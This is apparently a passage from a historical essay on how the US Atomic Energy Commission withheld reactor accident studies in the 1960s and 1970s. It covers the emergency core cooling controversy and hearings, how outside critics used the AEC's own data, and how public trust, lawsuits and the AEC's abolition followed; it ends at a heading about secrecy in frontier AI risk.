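Withholding the update clearly shaped how the AEC used WASH-1400. Its leaders wanted to answer the figures they had failed to publish, and they sent Rasmussen to do so before he had his results. Ramey's comparisons came from the same wish to reassure, and critics attacked them more than almost anything else. If the AEC had published the update in 1965, it would still have needed probabilities because of the China syndrome and the environmental laws, but it would have had less reason to promote the study in advance.

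How the secrecy affected people's reception of the study is harder to establish. The technical criticisms did not depend on the AEC's past conduct, and the NRC would have had the same grounds for its 1979 decision if the update had been public since 1965. The secrecy probably did hurt the study's reception among people who lived near reactors. When Caplan wrote to Muntzing, the draft of WASH-1400 had been out for comment for almost twelve weeks, but she did not mention it and asked for hearings on the study that the AEC had withheld.

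## What outside reviewers found about emergency cooling

The people of Oswego wanted the withheld study because they thought it would help them judge whether their reactors were safe. But Walker judges that the AEC deprived scientists and engineers of no vital insight by withholding it, and he seems right. Brookhaven's scientists had better computer methods for tracing how radioactivity would spread, but they assumed that the safeguards would fail. In one version of their worst case, radioactivity escaped because somebody had left a containment door open.

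Publication might still have affected safety by making some research look urgent. The drafts showed how much depended on emergency cooling, yet the AEC allowed years of delays in its main test of that cooling. Nobody can know whether readers would have forced the AEC to hurry. But starting in 1971, outsiders obtained the AEC's own evidence on emergency cooling, and the dispute that followed gives a much better idea of what they could add.

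### What the system has to do

In a working reactor, the centre of a fuel pellet is at about 4,000°F (2,200°C). Water flowing past the rods keeps the cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tube that holds the pellets, at about 600°F (320°C). If a large pipe breaks, the pressurised water turns to steam and rushes out, in what engineers call the blowdown. The chain reaction stops because it needs water to slow its neutrons, but the split atoms keep giving off heat, so the emergency system has only a minute or so to cover the core again.

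Emergency cooling can fail even when there is enough water. The water has to enter the reactor vessel against the escaping steam and rise through the narrow gaps between the fuel rods. Overheated cladding swells and can close those gaps. It also reacts with steam, which produces more heat, gives off hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. Brittle rods may shatter, and a heap of broken fuel is much harder to cool than upright rods with channels between them. The cladding can therefore fail at temperatures far below its melting point.

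### What the advisory committee achieved in private

The AEC already had expert critics on its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members came largely from universities and laboratories. The committee reviewed applications to build reactors and could see the AEC's evidence. It could recommend against a licence but not refuse one.

In November 1965 the committee wrote to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, about the small chance that the steel vessel around a reactor core would burst. The AEC released the letter with a statement defending its own research, and industry officials complained that the committee was raising academic questions. But within two years the AEC had drafted stricter guidelines for making and inspecting the vessels, and by July 1968 the committee was pleased with the progress.

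The committee's greatest success with emergency cooling came in the summer of 1966, when it delayed the Dresden and Indian Point applications after the China syndrome came up in their reviews. General Electric agreed to add a system for flooding the core to the proposed Dresden reactor and to one already under construction there, and Westinghouse planned two independent flooding systems for Indian Point. Owners of other reactors under construction later agreed to improve theirs. The committee didn't need publicity to get these changes because the companies wanted its approval.

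The committee also drafted a strongly worded letter to Seaborg, calling for a vigorous research programme and for designs that could withstand a core melt even if emergency cooling failed. On 8 September 1966 the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter. They feared that the public would misunderstand it, and people were already objecting to the Indian Point reactor. Some members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to withhold it in return for a task force.

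The task force had twelve members, half of them from industry. In October 1967 it reported that the containment might fail if emergency cooling failed, but that existing cooling systems were adequate. It recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could cope with a core melt. The AEC published the report, but did not mention the findings in its press release and removed the report's WASH number, which made copies harder to find.

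The committee got its way in 1965 with a public letter and failed in 1966 without one, but the two requests also differed. In 1965 it asked for better inspection of steel vessels, a modest request that the AEC's regulatory staff supported. In 1966 it wanted reactors designed to survive a core melt, which would have cost far more and which the staff thought less urgent if the cooling system was effective. Publication in 1966 would have put the disagreement on record, though it might not have changed the decision.

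The committee had much less influence over research. It had pressed since the early 1960s for realistic tests, especially in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho whose cooling water researchers would deliberately drain. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965. By early 1970 it did not expect the decisive experiments until late 1974. The contractor managed the work badly, and the AEC redesigned the project in 1967 to concentrate on emergency cooling. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, also wanted money for the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it burns. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were ordering dozens of these reactors.

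### The tests in Idaho and at Oak Ridge

In November and December 1970, Idaho researchers ran four preliminary tests for LOFT on a model with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

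The model had one cooling loop, whereas commercial reactors had two to four, so in a real plant the water might have reached the core by another route. The tests therefore did not show that a real system would fail, but they did show that the AEC could not rely on its computer programs, which had not predicted the result. Engineers had designed the real systems largely with such programs. One of the scientists was fairly sure that emergency water could flood a core, but he said his team could not quantify the margin of safety.

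Researchers at Oak Ridge overheated fuel rods and found that the cladding might swell by more than 100 percent. Industry experiments had indicated that it would swell by no more than 60 percent. Reactor makers also said that cladding would hold as long as it stayed below 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the advisory committee in March that his staff was no longer sure it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that several plants had adequate emergency cooling. He put a task force to work under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The researchers had also dismantled the model to build a better one and had no money to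 reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

### How the Union of Concerned Scientists learned of the tests

Price wanted no public discussion until the task force had reported. The AEC did not even tell the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep fully informed, until two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then wrote to the committee's chairman, and on 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page.

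The Union of Concerned Scientists was by then preparing to contest an operating licence for the Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Daniel Ford had noticed an official announcement that gave the public thirty days to ask for a hearing, and the group filed its request a few hours before the deadline. It then contacted opponents of other reactors. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter sympathetic to the critics, the group heard of the Idaho tests from Businessmen for the Public Interest, a Chicago group that opposed reactors around Lake Michigan.

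Ford worked with two physicists, Henry Kendall of MIT and James MacKenzie, and a nuclear engineer, Ian Forbes, who soon returned to full-time teaching. Kendall became the group's main technical expert, though he later admitted that at first he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

On 19 June, before the outside reviewers could publish anything, the AEC tried to settle the matter by announcing interim criteria for emergency cooling. After a pipe break, the cladding had to stay at or below 2,300°F (1,260°C), no more than 1 percent of it could react with steam or water, and the system had to cool it before it became brittle. Reactor makers also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost, which they put at a quarter to a third of the total. The criteria would require a few plants to cut power, by 7 or 8 percent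 at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2.

The AEC issued these rules before Hanauer's task force had finished its report. Walker attributes the haste mainly to politics, since the AEC wanted to protect its licensing programme and the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings. Exposure therefore harmed safety as well as helping it, because it led to a hastily written rule. The AEC could have avoided some of the pressure by announcing the test results itself in February.

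In July the union published its first report, which concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" after a pipe break and called for a halt to new operating licences. This went further than four tests on a nine-inch core could justify. The report also warned that a large release of radioactivity could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. The scientists estimated this by scaling up the AEC's 1957 study for the larger reactors of the 1970s. Brookhaven had done much the same calculation in 1965, with far more knowledge and better computers, but its results were still in the AEC's files.

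The second report, in October, was better. The union argued that the interim criteria rested on the false assumption that the core would keep its shape. The Oak Ridge tests had shown rods swelling, buckling and rupturing hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F limit. The union also objected that the AEC had not defined the point at which the cladding became too brittle.

### The visit to Oak Ridge

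The AEC had cancelled the fuel-rod experiments in June 1971, soon after the worrying results began to appear. William Cottrell, who ran nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded". He was not an opponent of the industry, and in 1964 he had told Brookhaven that its accident study would harm the prospects of nuclear power.

Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge in November and were surprised to find that the laboratory's experts shared many of their doubts. Donald Trauger, its associate director, reported the conversation to Shaw. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85 percent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block 70 to 100 percent of a cooling channel. He asked whether he was using the data properly, and Trauger told Shaw that Kendall was, within the limits of the data's accuracy.

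This is the clearest case of a technical contribution by outsiders. Using the AEC's own data, Kendall drew a conclusion that the agency's rules did not allow for, and the experimenters agreed with his method. He could do this because civilian reactor research was unclassified. The reports were hard to obtain, but Kendall, as an MIT physicist, could collect some on a visit to Oak Ridge, and Ford collected others at AEC headquarters when he went there as a consultant on environmental economics.

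In December Cottrell wrote to the AEC that his staff was not certain the interim criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of his superiors telephoned to ask for the letter back, saying it was only a draft. Cottrell later testified that it was not a draft. Also in December, the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2 decided it had too little information about emergency cooling to grant one. Facing the same argument at every new plant, the AEC called national hearings.

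### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearings opened in January 1972. The AEC would not let the environmental groups subpoena documents or witnesses, and it kept out both the advisory committee and its formal review of the criteria. But Myron Cherry, the groups' lawyer, had won the release of most of the staff memoranda he wanted.

These documents gave Cherry and Ford material to question the AEC's own witnesses. Morris Rosen, head of the staff branch that assessed the performance of safety systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had told the task force on 1 June 1971 that nobody could predict that performance with enough assurance to license reactors. Colmar testified that he had seen the weaknesses in February 1970, nine months before the Idaho tests, while correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs. He called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason".

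Norman Lauben, a member of Hanauer's task force, said that he could not support the group's testimony. If one quantity in the computer programs was 20 percent lower than the AEC supposed, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a core melt. Other witnesses had said that an error of this size was possible. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben but conceded that he understood the subject better. Hanauer also admitted that the three members of the advisory committee who knew most about emergency cooling had doubts about the criteria.

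P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod work the AEC had cancelled, submitted bland written testimony but was sharply critical in person. When Cherry asked him to support his claim that many colleagues agreed with him, he read out 28 names.

The hearings also revealed how the AEC had filtered its contractors' findings. J. Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety work for Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's main contractor for reactor safety research in Idaho. He testified that Shaw's office reviewed Aerojet's reports and had made the company cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He believed the office wanted to avoid answering questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", in the sense he thought Cherry intended, but said that reports should contain facts and not speculation. An agency may reasonably stop a contractor from guessing,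 but the removed passages concerned the question that mattered most to safety.

Dissent hurt the careers of some of these witnesses. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, as the hearings began, and he later left the agency. Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position in charge of safety work after he testified, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, protected staff members whom Shaw disliked by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control. Weinberg had also urged his experts to testify fully, and told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that no full-scale experiment had checked.

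Kendall then faced nearly two weeks of cross-examination by industry lawyers. Westinghouse's lawyer planned to test him on 24 technical disciplines but got no further than the second. Kendall readily agreed that the Oak Ridge engineers knew far more than he did, but said their difficulty was "that they are not heard".

### From 2,300 to 2,200 degrees

In closing statements in early 1973, General Electric accepted the interim criteria and the other manufacturers wanted weaker ones. Kendall and Ford thought the AEC had no basis for licensing the reactors. The AEC had already told its local boards in autumn 1972 to disregard the issue and proceed with 17 plants.

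On 28 December 1973 the commissioners adopted criteria close to those their regulatory staff had proposed. The adopted criteria became section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations.

| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Brittleness | Cool the cladding before it becomes brittle; no figure | Steam may oxidise no more than 17 percent of its thickness at any point |
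| Reaction with steam across the core | 1 percent of the cladding | 1 percent |
| Swelling and rupture | Core assumed to stay in a shape that water can cool | Calculations must not underestimate them |

Kendall called the changes "largely cosmetic", and 100 degrees does not sound like much. But zirconium oxidises much faster as it gets hotter. According to the Baker–Just equation, which the AEC told reactor makers to use, the time *t* that steam takes to oxidise cladding to a given depth depends on the absolute temperature *T*, in kelvins, like this:

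*t* is proportional to e^(22,900 ÷ *T*)

The two temperature limits are 1,533 and 1,478 kelvins. Cladding would take about 1.75 times as long to oxidize to the same depth at the lower limit as at the higher one.

The formula also shows why Cottrell's staff worried about the interim limit. Scaling from the two Oak Ridge results suggests that cladding would become significantly brittle after roughly four to six minutes at 2,300°F, or seven to ten minutes at 2,200°F. These estimates are rough, since brittleness depends on more than the depth of oxidation, but they mean that a limit on temperature alone could not protect the cladding if cooling was slow. The 17 percent rule also took account of time, and it replaced the vague language the union had objected to in October 1971.

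### Who found the errors

Insiders had found nearly all the serious problems first.

| Problem | Who knew, and when | Response inside the AEC | After outsiders had the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful computer programs | Colmar, February 1970 | Task force relied on them | Stricter rules for calculations |
| Emergency water missed the core | Idaho researchers, late 1970 | Task force, but no announcement | Interim criteria within four weeks of the *Post* story |
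| Cladding swelled and became brittle | Oak Ridge, early 1971 | Cancelled experiments | Lower temperature limit; limit on oxidation |
| Late and underfunded research | Advisory committee, from the early 1960s | Committees, but little money | Separate safety research office, 1973 |

The last column overstates what publicity achieved, because the task force would probably have produced some criteria anyway. The funding is better evidence of publicity's effect. Once the tests were public, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for emergency funds, which he had not done despite years of requests from the advisory committee. He got $2 million, though one of his managers thought the AEC needed $30 million to $40 million. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the second chairman after Seaborg, moved responsibility for safety research on ordinary reactors from Shaw to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of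 the advisory committee.

The committee also became more open. In August 1974 its chairman, Stratton, told Ray in *Release of ACRS Documents* (1974) that it would publish its minutes, its consultants' reports, and drafts it had discussed with outside groups. Until then, people had obtained some of these papers only through court orders or Freedom of Information requests. The committee would delete the names of members who had expressed particular views, so that they could still speak freely in closed sessions. The AEC could have offered its own staff the same protection much earlier.

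### The replies from the AEC and the industry

The AEC replied that a loss of coolant was very unlikely, that emergency cooling was one of many safeguards, and that the Idaho model did not resemble a power reactor. It also pointed out that it assumed the worst, including an instant, complete break in the largest pipe. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group that reviewed safety research, thought this assumption was unrealistic because "things don't break that way".

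Walker accepts much of this. He thinks the critics' emphasis on the failed tests obscured the favourable results of other experiments and the improvements made since 1966, and he notes that the remaining questions eventually proved resolvable. In LOFT's tests with a nuclear core, which finally began in December 1978, the cladding stayed well below the temperatures the computer programs had predicted. The industry was probably right that the systems had a good margin of safety, but the AEC had licensed dozens of large reactors before it had that evidence.

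Outsiders also missed a danger that the industry had seen. In the debate over the China syndrome, General Electric argued that the AEC concentrated on a few extreme accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. Wellock calls this argument prescient, and the findings of WASH-1400 later supported it. Kendall and Ford worked from the AEC's evidence and challenged its rules, so they spent two years arguing about the same accident the AEC focused on, a large pipe break.

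On this evidence, secrecy harmed safety mainly by delaying the point at which the people who controlled budgets and licences had to act on what engineers knew. It caused engineers to lose little knowledge about reactors. The delay over the swelling of fuel rods lasted nearly three years, from the Oak Ridge results in early 1971 to the final criteria. The delay in testing emergency cooling was longer, and publicity could not quickly make up for it. Outsiders were able to shorten these delays only because the reports were unclassified and experts at Oak Ridge were willing to talk to them.

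## How much public distrust followed from the disclosures

Public trust in the AEC certainly fell, but the evidence is weaker that the disclosure of hidden hazards caused the decline, or that the loss of trust ended the agency. Much of the decline came before the most damaging papers were public, so the disclosures explain only some of it. Distrust also changed policy, but usually together with other causes, such as a court ruling or an energy shortage.

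### What the polls asked

Walker collected the main published polls on nuclear power up to 1971. The table also includes a poll from 20 years after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

| Date | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | Fear of a nuclear plant in your community | 69% had "no fear" | 20% |
| Spring 1960 | Whether "atomic power should be used to produce electricity" | 64% | 6% |
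| 1967 | A nuclear plant in your area | 62% | No figure |
| 1969 | Nuclear power in your area | 50% | 27% |
| Early 1971 | Building a nuclear plant in your area | 44% | 30% |
| March 1999 | Building more nuclear plants in the United States | 26% | 60% |

The survey questions changed too much for the table to show a single trend. Someone may not fear a nuclear plant but still not want one, and many people like a technology less when it is near their home. The best comparison is between 1967 and 1971, because Walker describes those two surveys as similar. Support for a local plant fell by 18 points over that period.

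None of these polls included a question about trust in the AEC or its officials, so they are only indirect evidence about trust. People who distrusted the agency could still want the electricity from nuclear plants, and people could object to a plant near their homes even if they trusted the agency.

The early polls show that the first official statements about danger did little to reduce public support for reactors. The 1956 poll came a year after the AEC's report on fallout, and the 1960 poll came three years after WASH-740, though many respondents had probably never heard of that study. In 1965, the commissioners withheld the update to protect the industry from public hostility, but there was still little hostility at the time. A survey that year found 60.5 percent in favour of nuclear power and 3 percent against in Buchanan, New York, next to the Indian Point reactor. In Atlanta, which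 had no reactor and no special publicity, 45.3 percent were in favour and 7.7 percent against.

For the years after 1971, the longest-running poll series measured support for nuclear power in general. A large majority supported it until Three Mile Island, after which the public became ambivalent. A clear majority opposed it only after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, and that opposition lasted into the 21st century. Support has since recovered, and Gallup recently recorded its highest level to date, although people aged 55 and over still opposed a plant in their area by 59 to 39 percent.

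### What the dates rule out

The fall between 1967 and early 1971 cannot have come from the disclosures about emergency cooling, which began in May 1971, or from the update's papers, which came out in 1973. Pesonen's 1965 article was the only earlier exposure of the update, and it had no visible effect on national opinion.

The timing is weaker evidence after 1971. The majority in favour of reactors lasted until at least the late 1970s, which suggests that the papers released in 1973 did not turn the country against reactors. But the Arab oil embargo, which began in October 1973, gave Americans a strong reason to want another source of energy and could have hidden a real loss of trust. The disclosures may also have made people less willing to believe officials who reassured them during the Three Mile Island accident, but polls about power plants do not measure that.

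The disclosures also showed both that reactors were more dangerous than people had thought and that officials had kept this quiet. News of the danger could feed opposition even without any concealment. In 1969 Sheldon Novick's *The Careless Atom* and Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan's *Perils of the Peaceful Atom* both drew on the worst case in WASH-740, which the AEC had published 12 years earlier. The publishers' advertisements went much further than the books. One showed a mushroom cloud, although the authors acknowledged that an ordinary power reactor could not explode like a bomb. Officials' fears that critics would quote their numbers out of context therefore had some basis.

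### Why people already distrusted the AEC

By 1971 the AEC had plenty of evidence that people distrusted it. In September 1969 two of its commissioners debated critics before more than 1,000 people at the University of Vermont, and one of them called the meeting an "utter disaster". A member of Chairman Glenn Seaborg's staff concluded that the agency was "in deep trouble with the public". In December 1970 radical scientists disrupted a meeting where Seaborg was about to speak and accused him of a "crime of science against the American people". When the AEC proposed to bury reactor waste in a Kansas salt mine, the *Washington Post* saw "a basic distrust of the AEC" in the opposition.

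Most of these disputes did not depend on secrets. In 1969 the main complaint was the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and lakes. Then John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, argued that radiation from nuclear plants could cause 17,000 cancer deaths a year. The AEC disputed their calculation but could not prove that small doses were harmless. Reactor safety became the main issue only in 1971.

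Walker gives several reasons why the critics gained ground, beginning with a general loss of faith in government and science, largely because of the Vietnam War. Louis Roddis, the president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, observed in 1970 that the government had already played down the dangers of nerve gas, DDT and X-rays from colour televisions, and wondered why anyone should believe the industry about reactors. A student in Vermont who had listened to a scientist from Brookhaven said, "We can't believe him. He works for the government."

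The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked how much of the time people thought they could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. About three-quarters answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in 1964, a little over half in 1970, and about a third in 1974. The Watergate scandal accounts for much of the last drop. The Senate's televised Watergate hearings began in May 1973, at about the time the AEC decided to release the update, so no national poll could separate the effects of the two.

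The industry had also changed. Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in 1966, and the new plants were three or four times as large as those the AEC had licensed by 1962. More communities now faced having a reactor nearby, and most protesters were local people worried about a particular site. The growing environmental movement gave them allies and, from 1970, a federal law to use in court. Some opposition was self-interested or staged. The president of the miners' union attacked "atomic energy monsters". In another protest, women led white ducks past the AEC's headquarters to accuse it of ducking safety issues, and some of the supposed Long Island housewives were hired models.

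The AEC also "sabotaged its own credibility," Walker writes, by putting the industry's growth ahead of unresolved safety questions. His examples are its reluctance to regulate warm-water discharges, its resistance to the new environmental law, its refusal to let states set stricter radiation limits, and its hasty rules on emergency cooling. He does not include the withheld update. His book ends in 1971, before the papers on the update came out, but people did not need to know about it to see that the AEC usually sided with the industry.

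In 1969 the AEC blamed much of the criticism it faced on "ignorance, misinformation, or unfounded fears", and it made more films, prepared radio programmes and sent its commissioners to meet editors. It had already renamed some of the alarming terms in its regulations. The "hazards summary report" that reactor owners submitted became a "safety analysis report", and the "maximum credible accident" became the "design basis accident". In 1969 the commissioners also set up a task force on public acceptance and told it to work without calling attention to its purpose, which was strong evidence for critics who accused the AEC of promoting what it regulated.

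### What bad news does to trust

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. He rejected the view that they come from public ignorance or irrationality.

Slovic's evidence included a survey of 103 college students. According to the archive record (Slovic, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, 1998), each student imagined a nuclear plant in their own community and read 45 invented news events about its management. They rated how much each event would raise or lower their trust, as if they had heard nothing else. Some events were opposites, such as one in which the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments and another in which inspectors found the records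 poor.

The bad events lowered trust more than the good ones raised it, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. The ratings don't show how many good events it would take to offset a bad one. Only one good event, the creation of a local advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down, had a strong effect on many of the students. The AEC never offered the people of Oswego or Plymouth anything like this.

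*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes one reason for the asymmetry. People want to see many honest acts before they call someone honest, but a few dishonest ones are enough to lose that reputation. An agency that has told the truth about most things can therefore lose a great deal of trust when people catch it hiding one thing.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to the AEC. The students imagined how they would feel about a fictitious plant, and they might react differently to news about a real one. They also answered after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when most Americans already opposed new plants. Because they judged each event alone, the survey cannot show how a scandal affects people who have heard many other things about the same agency. It also measured reactions to good and bad management,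 so it cannot separate the effect of a hazard from the effect of hiding one.

Later studies found that people's existing beliefs strongly affect how they respond to news about a hazard. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news. For *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted the news to fit those views. Bad news had a greater effect than good news only on those in the middle.

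In the early 1971 poll, 44 percent said they would support a local plant, 30 percent said they would object, and 26 percent did neither. If Americans reacted to the 1973 disclosures as Britons did in 2004, convinced opponents would have taken the released papers as confirmation and convinced supporters would have discounted them. Most of the real change would have come from the undecided 26 percent. That group was too small to produce a collapse in the polls but large enough to matter in a local vote. In May 1970, voters in Eugene, Oregon, narrowly reversed their earlier approval of a nuclear plant.

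Eiser and White found that news about a policy changes trust more than news about a single event, because people learn about many future decisions from a policy. This makes the concealment look more damaging. A cracked pipe is a single event, but the news that officials had decided not to publish a study, and then denied that it existed, was closer to news of a policy, since readers could reasonably wonder what else the AEC had handled in the same way.

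Most research on trust and risk consists of surveys, and Siegrist (2021) warns in *Trust and Risk Perception* that surveys can tell us little about causes. The AEC probably lost more trust when the update was exposed than it would have lost by publishing it in 1965, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Baby teeth

Distrust over fallout began earlier and spread to reactors. Walker traces the first local protests against nuclear plants to the debate over weapons tests, because opponents of the plants proposed for New York City and Bodega Bay compared the radiation from reactors with fallout. Some people took part in both campaigns. The biologist Barry Commoner and his colleagues founded the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information during the fallout controversy. The group later questioned the benefits of nuclear power, and Novick, who wrote *The Careless Atom*, came from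 the group. The nuclear industry took it seriously because its members included respected scientists and physicians and its tone was restrained.

In December 1958 the committee began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. Fallout contains strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves in the body much like calcium. It falls on pasture, cows eat it, and children who drink the milk build it into their teeth and bones. A tooth takes up most of its calcium while it is forming, so its strontium-90 content reflects the diet of the mother and baby at that time. The committee could sort the teeth by the children's year of birth and measure the strontium-90 in each group to track contamination from year to year.

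The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The committee eventually collected some 300,000 teeth, and children born in 1963, after the heaviest testing, had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950. The survey measured only exposure, so it did not show that any child had become sick. But it gave parents evidence about contamination in milk that did not depend on the AEC's statements or classified documents.

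The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the Bravo test as an impetus for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. The tooth survey added to public pressure for a treaty. Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also helped bring it about, so distrust of the AEC's assurances was one of several causes.

### Sheep, cancer and the courts

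In the spring of 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died in southern Utah and Nevada, downwind of the Nevada test site, after a series of nuclear tests. The ranchers sued the government, its witnesses denied that radiation was to blame, and in 1956 Judge Sherman Christensen ruled for the government in *Bulloch v. United States*. In the late 1970s congressional investigators released documents indicating that the AEC had withheld evidence and pressured veterinarians who suspected radiation. In 1982 Christensen decided that the government had deceived him, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court overruled him the next year, and in 1986 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

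The human cases went further but ended in the same way. Nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers in *Allen v. United States*, and the court tried 24 of their claims as a sample. In 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins found that the government had negligently failed to warn people or to measure their exposure properly, and ruled for the plaintiffs in ten cases. The appeals court reversed him in 1987. It held that the conduct of the tests was covered by an exception for officials' policy judgments, even poor ones, in the law that allows citizens to sue the federal government. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision in 1988.

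In 1982, four servicemen exposed to Bravo's fallout also sued, alleging a conspiracy to conceal scientific information. One of them, Gene Curbow, said that "a mixture of patriotism and ignorance" had kept him from speaking out earlier. According to the museum, the allegation remains unproven.

The disclosures gave these plaintiffs better evidence, and two federal judges accepted much of it, but the plaintiffs still had no legal right to payment, so they turned to Congress. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation and set fixed payments of $50,000 for people with certain cancers who had lived in listed downwind counties, $75,000 for participants in the tests and $100,000 for uranium miners. Claimants had to show where they had been and what illness they had, but not that radiation had caused it. The programme had paid out about $2.6 billion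 when it lapsed in June 2024.

Congress revived and expanded the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in the tax and spending law of July 2025. Downwinders and test participants now receive $100,000, and the area where downwinders qualify includes all of Utah, New Mexico and Idaho. The 1990 act had left New Mexico out of that area, although the first atomic bomb exploded there. The 2025 law also covers some people who lived near wartime nuclear waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants must file by the end of 2027.

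### The Marshallese claims

The law does not cover the Marshall Islands, whose people received the highest doses. Their claims went through the agreement that made the islands independent in 1986. The United States put $150 million into a trust fund, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded compensation for cancers, burns and birth defects. A former public advocate at the tribunal said the $150 million figure "was completely pulled out of the air". By the early 2000s the tribunal could no longer pay its awards in full. The agreement let the islanders ask for more money if circumstances changed, but the Supreme Court rejected their petition in 2010. According to the US embassy, American payments to the affected communities, including medical care and resettlement, had totaled more than $604 million.

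That year scientists at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout might account for 1.6 percent of all cancers among people who lived in the islands between 1948 and 1970, or about 170 of more than 10,000 cases. On Rongelap the estimate was 55 percent. A court that asks whether radiation more likely than not caused an illness might therefore accept a typical claim from Rongelap and reject nearly all the others, even though fallout probably caused some of those cancers too. A scheme like the 1990 Act avoids this problem by paying everyone who meets its conditions.

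The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining radiation. The *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, carried them. No poll recorded what they thought of American assurances about safety, but their departure is strong evidence of distrust.

### Why Congress abolished the AEC

Distrust had begun to change American reactor policy before Congress acted. The AEC tightened its limits on radioactive emissions in 1970 and 1971, partly to reassure the public, and utilities agreed to build cooling towers. In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would no longer fight its battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". The industry kept growing despite falling support in the polls. Utilities announced 28 new reactors in 1971, and campaigns for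 a moratorium failed in five states. A July 1971 court ruling that forced the AEC to rewrite its environmental reviews did far more than falling support to delay licences.

Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, traces the AEC's combination of duties to the American plan of 1946 for an international body that would both develop and control atomic energy. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan, but Congress kept the idea for the domestic agency. By the late 1960s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a hen house. In October 1969 Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York proposed a bill to transfer its regulatory work to the Public Health Service, but the bill made no progress.

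The energy shortage led President Richard Nixon to back the idea. In June 1973 he asked Congress for a new agency to develop every kind of energy, with the AEC's laboratories at its centre, and for a separate body to regulate nuclear power. The oil embargo that autumn made the request urgent. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. In January 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons work, and the NRC became the nuclear regulator.

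Supporters of nuclear power had reason to accept splitting the AEC. An agency that would also develop coal and solar power could not credibly judge reactors, and the industry needed a regulator whose approval people would trust. Critics wanted the split because they thought the AEC had been too lenient.

The form of the law gives a rough idea of how much the AEC's credibility mattered. If credibility had been the only problem, Congress could have moved the regulators out and left the rest of the agency alone, as Bingham proposed. It dissolved the whole agency because Nixon and Ford wanted a larger one for energy research. But the energy shortage does not explain why Congress created an independent safety regulator. The distrust that had built up since the late 1960s over warm water, radiation limits and emergency cooling better explains that part of the law. The papers released in 1973 may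 have strengthened the case for an independent regulator, but the *New York Times* report on why officials had withheld them could not have, because it appeared a month after Ford signed the law.

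## What is already secret about frontier AI risk

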